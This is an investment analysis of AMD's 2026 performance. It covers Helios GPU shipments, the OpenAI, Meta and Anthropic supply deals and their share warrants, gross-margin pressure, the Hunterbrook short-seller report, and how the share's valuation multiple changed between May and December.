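### The timetable and what happened

AMD largely kept to the schedule it had given in May.

| | Plan in May 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | Launch later in 2026 | AMD launched it in July and began shipments for revenue in the third quarter |
| First Helios volume | Third quarter | AMD shipped MI455X GPUs in volume, and five large customers were running their first racks |
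| Steep increase in Helios | Fourth quarter, continuing into 2027 | Under way, according to AMD's November forecast |
| Verano | No date | No reported shipments |
| AI revenue in 2027 | Tens of billions of dollars | AMD expected low $40 billions in September and faster growth in November |

At the July event, Su said Helios was "in full production" and would start shipping at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. That was the latest date that would still meet the May target. In its August report, AMD (2026) again said Helios was beginning to ramp up. In November Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the customers with racks already running.

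Most deliveries were still to come. OpenAI's head of computing strategy, Sachin Katti, said in July that the company's large-scale use of Helios would start toward the end of 2026 and accelerate through 2027. Meta was still testing early systems in November, according to Reuters, as cited in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026). On 2 December, EconoTimes wrote that HPE still planned to launch its Helios racks in 2026.

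Venice went more smoothly. Server makers had committed to more than 240 Venice models, 20% more than for Turin, and expected to have the first on sale by the end of the year. Cloud companies were installing the chips in the fourth quarter and planned to rent them to customers from early 2027.

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast shows how quickly it thought Helios would grow. The company expected revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). With PC sales slowing, nearly all of the $3.6 billion increase has to come from data centers. CPUs will account for some of it, but they were already in short supply, so their sales are unlikely to grow by that much in three months.

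The 2027 forecast of $42 billion in GPU sales averages $10.5 billion a quarter. AMD's server revenue was probably at least $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on the earlier estimate of about $10 billion for 2025 and its growth since then. That leaves at most about $3.5 billion of that quarter's $8.5 billion in data center revenue for GPUs and other products. To meet the forecast, AMD's quarterly GPU revenue would have to average about three times that much in 2027.

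In November Su said AMD had planned the land and power for these GPUs with its customers. That planning makes the forecast more credible than one based on general interest, but construction delays or a memory shortage could still postpone the sales. By December 2026 AMD had shown that Helios worked and could ship, but not that it could deliver thousands of racks.

### The OpenAI and Meta contracts

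Two customers account for much of the planned demand. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, and Meta agreed to the same amount in February 2026. Both planned to begin with one gigawatt of MI450-series GPUs in the second half of 2026, with Meta using a custom version. In July Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027.

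Hu said each gigawatt for Meta would bring AMD "significant double-digit billions" of dollars, according to MarketBeat. The Meta deal is reportedly worth up to $60 billion for 6 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt, which is the bottom of her range. AMD's plans for 2027 imply about $14 billion per gigawatt.

These values make it very unlikely that both customers will receive their first full gigawatt by the end of 2026. AMD's forecasts imply about $21 billion of data center revenue in the second half of the year, and CPUs probably brought in about half of that. The other $10 billion or so, which includes sales to all other customers, would pay for one gigawatt at most, so anyone who expected 2 gigawatts of sales in that half-year would have been far off. AMD would not have broken its promise, which was only that shipments would begin in 2026.

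The "up to" amounts are maximums, and neither Meta nor OpenAI depends on AMD alone. A week before the AMD deal, Nvidia announced that it would supply Meta with "millions" of its chips, according to *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*. OpenAI is developing its own accelerator and chose AMD's Turin as the CPU for it. That is good for EPYC, but OpenAI may need fewer of AMD's accelerators as it makes its own.

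It also wasn't clear at first how OpenAI would pay. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, less than half the price of a single gigawatt, and used up $2.5 billion of cash in the same period.

### How the share warrants work

AMD's warrants gave both customers a reason to keep buying. Suppose a chip maker gives a customer a warrant to buy 20 million of its shares at one cent each. The customer can use the warrant only after it has bought $12 billion of chips and the share price has reached $300.

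| Chips bought | Share price | Shares the customer can buy | Value of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $400 | none | – |
| $12 billion | $250 | none yet | – |
| $12 billion | $300 | 20 million | $6 billion |
| $12 billion | $400 | 20 million | $8 billion |

In the last row, the customer pays $200,000 for shares worth $8 billion, so it effectively gets back two-thirds of what it spent on chips. The chip maker keeps its $12 billion in cash, but its other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company.

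AMD (2025) gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each, and Meta has a warrant for the same number. The first group of shares becomes available after a customer's first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the last only after all 6 gigawatts and once AMD's share price has reached $600. The customers must also meet technical and commercial conditions. AMD's regulatory filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, shows that Meta's warrant includes share-price thresholds and expires in February 2031. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* mistakenly says that Meta's warrant has no such thresholds.

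If both customers eventually bought all their shares, they would own about 16% of AMD. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) gives a similar figure. The profit estimated earlier for 2029 would fall from $21 a share to less than $18. AMD began recording the cost in the third quarter of 2026, when it took a charge of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, because shipments under the two contracts had started. No cash left the company, but shareholders bear a real cost, as they do when a company pays employees in shares.

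At $600 a share, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $60 billion it was reportedly spending on the chips. At a margin of 45%, AMD's gross profit on those chips would be about $27 billion. On this simple count, AMD's other shareholders would give up more than three times what they earned from the sale.

AMD's existing shareholders could still gain overall. AMD was worth about $320 billion just before the Meta deal. At $600 a share, their shares would be worth about $980 billion. The deal would have been good for them if it had added more than $96 billion to AMD's total value, for example by persuading other customers to trust its GPUs. That is possible, but nobody can measure how much the deal added, because AMD's shares also rose for other reasons, including the demand for CPUs. Someone who bought at $421 on 6 May paid a price that already included part of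 the rise, and would gain 42% if the shares reached $600.

### Why critics call the deals circular

In these deals, unlike in an ordinary sale, some of the customer's money could come from AMD's own shares. A large order raises AMD's share price, which makes the customer's warrant more valuable. The customer can eventually sell its shares and spend the money on more AMD chips, and investors may take those purchases as further evidence of demand. If AMD's shares fell instead, the warrants would be worth less, and customers would have less reason to keep buying when AMD most needed orders.

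The first step of the loop was visible in February, when AMD's shares rose by more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement (Fortune, 2026). The rise added about $29 billion to AMD's value, almost as much as the 160 million shares were worth at the time.

The Anthropic deal is more directly circular, since AMD is investing in a company that will buy its chips. But at $10 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $28 billion, so AMD's $5 billion could pay for at most a quarter. Other chip companies have made similar arrangements. Marvell gave warrants to Google, Qualcomm to Amazon, and Cerebras to OpenAI.

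AMD responds that the warrants align its customers' interests with its own. Su said Meta was taking a big bet on AMD and would share in the gains only if AMD's shareholders did well. The argument has some merit. A customer that owns part of AMD has a reason to help it fix faulty software instead of switching to Nvidia, and AMD gives away nothing if the customer doesn't buy.

AMD also expects the Meta deal to add to its earnings, which looks right while Meta is buying. Spread over five years, $60 billion is $12 billion a year, which would bring in about $4.7 billion after tax at a 45% gross margin, before any extra operating expenses. If AMD were earning $20 a share, it would need only about $3.2 billion of that to offset 160 million additional shares. But those shares would remain after Meta stopped buying, so the deal helps shareholders in the long run only if the orders continue or lead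 to others.

Critics question whether AMD could have sold the GPUs without the warrants. O'Donnell told Reuters that incentives had played some part, but that the bigger reason was pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia. Microsoft and Oracle's early use of Helios supports that explanation, because neither is among the customers reported to have warrants. Another order of several gigawatts would be stronger evidence if AMD won it without giving away shares or investing in the buyer.

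### Why the new GPUs lower gross margin

The MI450 series earns a lower gross margin than AMD's average partly because of the cost of memory. AMD buys HBM4 from companies such as Samsung, and if it passes on the cost without a markup, its revenue rises but its profit doesn't. A GPU that costs $20,000 to make and sells for $40,000 has a gross margin of 50%. If AMD adds $10,000 of memory and charges $10,000 more, its profit is still $20,000, but the margin falls to 40%. The same happens with any other parts of a rack that AMD buys and resells at cost.

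New chips also tend to be expensive to make at first, because more of them have defects and manufacturers are still learning to assemble them. Customers who order gigawatts at a time can also demand low prices. Hu expected AMD to improve the margin later through better prices and, above all, lower costs as production grew.

The effect on margins has been small so far. AMD's non-GAAP gross margin was 56% in the third quarter of 2026, and the company forecast about 55% for the fourth. Analysts had expected 55.3% to 55.5%, according to *AMD Quartalszahlen* (2026). Strong sales of higher-margin server CPUs made up for much of the difference, as Hu had predicted.

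The forecast still implies that the additional sales are less profitable. AMD expects $3.6 billion more revenue than in the third quarter and about $1.9 billion more gross profit, a margin of roughly 51% on the additional sales. Part of that revenue comes from CPUs, so the margin on the new GPUs is probably below 50%. Shareholders would nevertheless be better off, because gross profit would rise by about 25% in a single quarter even as the overall gross margin slipped from 56% on revenue of $13.4 billion to 55% on $17 billion.

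The pressure will be greater in 2027, when GPUs make up much more of AMD's sales. Su expected the company's revenue to grow more than 80% that year, to at least $94 billion. The table is based on an assumed $42 billion in GPU revenue and an assumed gross margin of 60% on all other revenue.

| Gross margin on GPUs | AMD's overall gross margin |
|---|---|
| 40% | 51% |
| 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 55% | 58% |

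AMD's long-term target for gross margin is 55% to 58%. To reach the bottom of that range, it would need a gross margin of about 49% on its GPUs. If that margin were 45%, AMD's gross profit in 2027 would be about $1.6 billion lower.

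## Whether profits have caught up with the May share price

AMD met or beat almost every forecast it gave in May, and analysts came to expect much higher profits. Yet on 4 December its shares traded at about $448, only 6% above their 6 May close of $421, after climbing past $640 in between.

### AMD's forecasts and its results

The table compares AMD's forecasts from May, August and November with its results. The second-quarter results come from AMD (2026), and the third-quarter results from Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026).

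| | Forecast | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 revenue | $10.9 billion to $11.5 billion | May | $11.54 billion |
| Q2 gross margin | about 56% | May | 56% |
| Q2 operating expenses | about $3.3 billion | May | $3.39 billion |
| Q2 server CPU revenue | up more than 70% on the year | May | up more than 70% |
| Q2 Data Center revenue | up at least 10% on the quarter | May | $6.7 billion, up 16% on the quarter and 107% on the year |
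| Second-half server revenue | "strong" growth in May, more than 80% in August | May and August | more than doubled in Q3 |
| Q3 revenue | $12.7 billion to $13.3 billion | August | $13.38 billion |
| Q3 Data Center revenue | no figure | – | $8.5 billion, up 97% on the year |
| Q4 revenue | about $17 billion | November | due in early 2027 |

AMD's revenue was just above the top of its forecast range in both quarters. Spending was the only miss, exceeding the company's forecast by about 3% for the second quarter in a row.

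AMD reports server growth only as "more than" a round number, so outsiders can't tell how far it exceeded 70%. Su said in August that sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each grown faster than that and exceeded AMD's outlook, according to 林 in *蘇姿丰喊AI週期才剛開始 AMD揭Helios需求超預期*. Growth in the third quarter is more impressive, since server revenue more than doubled.

AMD expects Data Center revenue to rise about 50% from the third quarter to the fourth, which would bring it to about $12.8 billion. That leaves $4.2 billion of the $17 billion for everything else, compared with $4.8 billion in the third quarter. AMD therefore expects its PC, gaming and embedded businesses to shrink by about 13% in three months.

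AMD also expects AI accelerators to bring in more revenue than server CPUs for the first time, according to Multiplayer.it's *I PC costano troppo e la domanda frena*. Investors bought the shares in May largely because of a CPU forecast, but GPUs will probably supply most of AMD's growth at the end of the year.

### Weak quarters in 2025 flatter the growth rates

US export controls on MI308 GPUs reduced AMD's sales to China in 2025, which inflates some of its 2026 growth rates.

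AMD took an $800 million charge for these chips in the second quarter of 2025, which lowered its profit for that quarter. Its non-GAAP operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was 245% higher, but the increase is 82% if the charge is excluded from the 2025 figure.

The charge didn't affect revenue, but the lost sales reduced it. Data Center revenue fell from $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the second. If it had stayed at $3.7 billion, growth in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about 81% instead of 107%.

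Most of this distortion is in GPUs. S&P Global puts AMD's data center GPU revenue at $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 209%, which means it was only about $0.9 billion a year earlier. The rest of the segment, mostly server CPUs, grew about 68%. That is close to the growth AMD reported for server CPUs, so the China problem doesn't explain the CPU growth that investors cared about in May.

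The third quarter of 2025 also included no MI308 sales to China (AMD, 2025). AMD sold about $390 million of the chips there in the following quarter. If it had sold as many in the third quarter of 2025, Data Center growth in the third quarter of 2026 would have been 81% instead of 97%, still well above the 57% that AMD reported in May.

### Profit, costs and cash

By the third quarter, operating expenses were no longer growing faster than revenue. Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026) lists a non-GAAP operating profit of $3.92 billion and a gross margin of 56%, which implies operating expenses of about $3.6 billion. That was about 30% more than a year earlier, while revenue had risen 45%.

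| | Operating expenses as a share of revenue | Non-GAAP operating margin | Non-GAAP profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 31% | 25% | $1.37 |
| Q2 2026 | 29% | 27% | $1.66 |
| Q3 2026 | about 27% | 29% | $2.09 |

AMD's long-term target is for operating expenses to be 20% to 23% of revenue. The company expects revenue to grow more than twice as fast as operating expenses in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. If revenue grew 80% and operating expenses grew 40%, expenses would fall to about 21% of revenue, so AMD could reach its target range much sooner than seemed likely in May.

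The improvement doesn't show in AMD's cash flow. Free cash flow was $554 million in the third quarter, or 4% of revenue, down from a record $2.6 billion in the first. Growing inventory had tied up cash, which AMD will get back only if the chips sell.

AMD is also investing cash in its customers. It invested $1 billion in Meta's share offering in October and agreed to buy $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026). The two investments total more than six times AMD's third-quarter free cash flow. AMD can afford them for now because it had $8.7 billion more cash than debt at the end of September.

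GAAP profit for the quarter rose 95% to $2.43 billion, but that figure includes a $555 million tax credit and the $1.1 billion charge for customers' warrants, according to the German-language summary *AMD* (2026). GAAP operating profit, which includes neither item, is a better guide to how the business did, and it rose 123%.

### The share price from August to December

Investors had paid for more than the average forecast, so beating it didn't stop AMD's shares from falling after the August report. They fell almost 9% in late trading because the $13 billion forecast for the third quarter fell short of Wall Street's highest expectations, according to 聯合新聞網's *AMD財報／蘇姿丰說了什麼？*. They were still down more than 5% the next morning, according to Lilly's (2026) *AMD Revenue Hits Record High Amid 2X Data Center Sales Surge*. Yet analysts raised their revenue and profit forecasts after the report.

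The shares recovered and reached a record close of $649.42 on 6 October, according to the German article *AMD-Aktie* (2026). At that price AMD was worth about $1.06 trillion. The November prices in the table come from Freedom Bunker and from IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Plunges Nearly 10%*.

| | Share price | Change from the 6 May close |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, close | $421.39 | – |
| 6 October, record close | $649.42 | up 54% |
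| 3 November, close before the Q3 results | $483.90 | up 15% |
| 18 November, close | $530.14 | up 26% |
| 19 November, close | $489.19 | up 16% |
| 20 November, 11:13am | $442.34 | up 5% |
| 4 December, during trading | about $448 | up 6% |

AMD lost a quarter of its value in the four weeks after 6 October, before it had published anything about the quarter. Investors increasingly feared that the AI boom was slowing, and a weak forecast from Intel in late October added to their worries, according to The Indian Express' *AMD forecast eases AI spending fears as data-center sales surge*. Intel's problem was mainly with PCs, so the fear about AI spending matters far more to AMD.

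AMD's results on 3 November partly eased that fear. The $17 billion forecast was about 5% above the $16.2 billion that analysts expected, and the shares rose 8% in late trading. But a forecast for one quarter, or even for 2027, can't show whether cloud companies will keep spending this much in 2028 and beyond.

### The short seller's report

On 19 November the investigative publication Hunterbrook Media published *AMD Has Its Own China Problem*. Its sister fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had already sold AMD short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The fund also owned shares in comparable companies, so it stood to gain if AMD's shares did worse than theirs, even in a rising market.

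The main allegation concerned Inspur Information, a Chinese server maker also known as IEIT Systems. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put Inspur on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to the firms on it. Hunterbrook alleged that Inspur had since received at least six newer versions of AMD firmware, the software that starts up a server, most recently on 19 October. It also reported finding similar firmware at Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in the US.

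AMD replied that the claims "misrepresent AMD's business practices and relationships" and that it complied with US export law, according to Protos' *AMD loses $67 billion over China concerns*. Hunterbrook conceded that its documents didn't prove a breach of export law. By 20 November, regulators had neither confirmed the claims nor announced any action against AMD.

The allegation is about firmware, not smuggled AI chips, so even if Hunterbrook is right, it has little bearing on AMD's future sales. The larger danger is that AMD will be investigated. Nvidia was already under investigation over alleged export violations, and the chairman of a congressional committee on China said scrutiny of chipmakers would go beyond Nvidia.

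Hunterbrook also criticized AMD for financing its own customers and called it "the Silicon Valley Bank of AI", after the American bank that collapsed in 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The criticism of these circular deals is reasonable, but the comparison is poor because AMD has no depositors and has more cash than debt.

AMD's shares fell by as much as 11% that day, according to the Financial Times' *AMD shares fall after short seller report on China links* (2026). They closed down 7.7%, which took about $67 billion off AMD's market value. The US added to the bad news that day by starting to require licenses for shipping certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

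Customers with billing addresses in China, Hong Kong and Singapore accounted for about 35% of AMD's revenue in 2025. That figure greatly overstates the risk from the new rule, because the rule doesn't cover most of AMD's products and a billing address doesn't show where the chips end up. The rule could still delay some orders, and its timing makes it impossible to say how much of the $67 billion was due to Hunterbrook.

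The next day's fall had more to do with the industry than with AMD. AMD was down almost 10% by late morning, while Micron lost about 12% and Nvidia nearly 6%. Investors were again worried about tighter limits on sales to China and whether AI spending would pay off.

Short sellers increased their bets against AMD to 49 million shares in November, their largest build-up in at least a year, according to *AMD Aktie* (2026), a German article. That is only about 3% of AMD's shares, so most investors who doubted the company sold their shares or stayed away.

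### How the multiple changed

On 6 May AMD's share price of $421 was about 42 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the next year, which implies a forecast of about $10.00. In early November CNA put the multiple at about 31. If CNA used the 3 November close of $483.90, analysts then expected about $15.60 a share. On that forecast, the early December price of $448 was about 29 times expected profit.

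| | 6 May | 4 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $421 | $448 | up 6% |
| Expected profit per share over the next year | $10.00 | $15.60 | up 56% |
| Forward multiple | 42 | 29 | down 32% |

The multiple fell entirely because expected profit rose. The share price also rose slightly, which on its own would have lifted the multiple to about 45. At 42 times expected profit, the shares would have cost about $655 in December, almost exactly their October record. If expected profit had stayed at $10.00 and the multiple had still fallen to 29, they would have cost about $290.

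In the October fall, AMD's share price dropped 31% between its record and 4 December, while the company raised its forecasts. So this time the multiple fell because investors were paying less for the same expected profit, not because analysts expected AMD to earn more.

AMD's own plans support the estimate of $15.60. The company expects revenue of at least $94 billion in 2027. If its gross margin is 54% and its operating expenses grow 40% from about $13.9 billion in 2026, it would earn about $27 billion after tax at 13%, or $16.40 a share. If AMD meets its current forecasts, it will earn more in 2027 than Morgan Stanley, Bank of America or Bernstein expected when they set their May price targets.

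But much of the 56% increase would have happened even if analysts hadn't raised their forecasts. In May, "the next year" ran until the spring of 2027. By November it covered most of 2027, a period in which they had already expected AMD to earn far more. On Bank of America's May forecasts, this shift alone raises expected profit by about 30%. At a constant share price of $421, that would have lowered the multiple from 42 to about 32.

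The remaining increase, about 20%, came from higher profit forecasts. If Reuters used the share price from before the May jump, expected profit was about $8.80 per share at the time, and the part due to higher forecasts rises to about 35%.

### What each side can claim

Defenders of the May price can point out that AMD's shares no longer cost more than usual relative to expected profit. They trade at 29 times expected profit, slightly below the five-year average of 30. Expected profit rose by more than the 41% needed to bring the multiple down to that average at the May price, and the share price also rose slightly. Someone who bought at the 6 May close and still held the shares on 4 December had earned about 10% a year, the rate assumed in the earlier valuations.

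People who thought the price was too high can reply that this return depended heavily on lucky timing. Someone who bought at the October record had lost 31% by early December, even though AMD kept beating its forecasts. If expected profit rises 56% while the price rises only 6%, investors in May had probably already paid for much of the good news that followed. That was the main danger suggested by the comparison with Intel in 2000, although AMD's May buyers made a small gain.

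Skeptics also have a good case that profits haven't caught up with the share price yet. The next table divides that price by the non-GAAP profit AMD has already reported.

| Profit measure | Multiple on 6 May | Multiple on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Last four reported quarters | 92 | 67 |
| Latest reported quarter, times four | 77 | 54 |
| Analysts' forecast for the next year | 42 | 29 |

The price-to-earnings ratio of 92 is too high because it includes the MI308 charge of 2025, without which it would be about 84. All three measures fell by roughly a third, but at $448 AMD's shares still cost 54 times its annualized third-quarter earnings. To earn $15.60 a share in a year, AMD needs an average of $3.90 a quarter, almost twice the $2.09 it earned in the third.

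The fourth quarter should close part of the gap. On revenue of $17 billion, a gross margin of 55% and operating expenses of about $3.8 billion, AMD would earn about $2.90 a share. Closing the rest depends mainly on the GPU sales planned for 2027. If AMD sold only half of the $42 billion of GPUs in the earlier estimate, at a gross margin of 45%, its 2027 profit would be about $11.50 a share instead of $16.40. A price of $448 would be 39 times that profit, nearly as high as the multiple in May.
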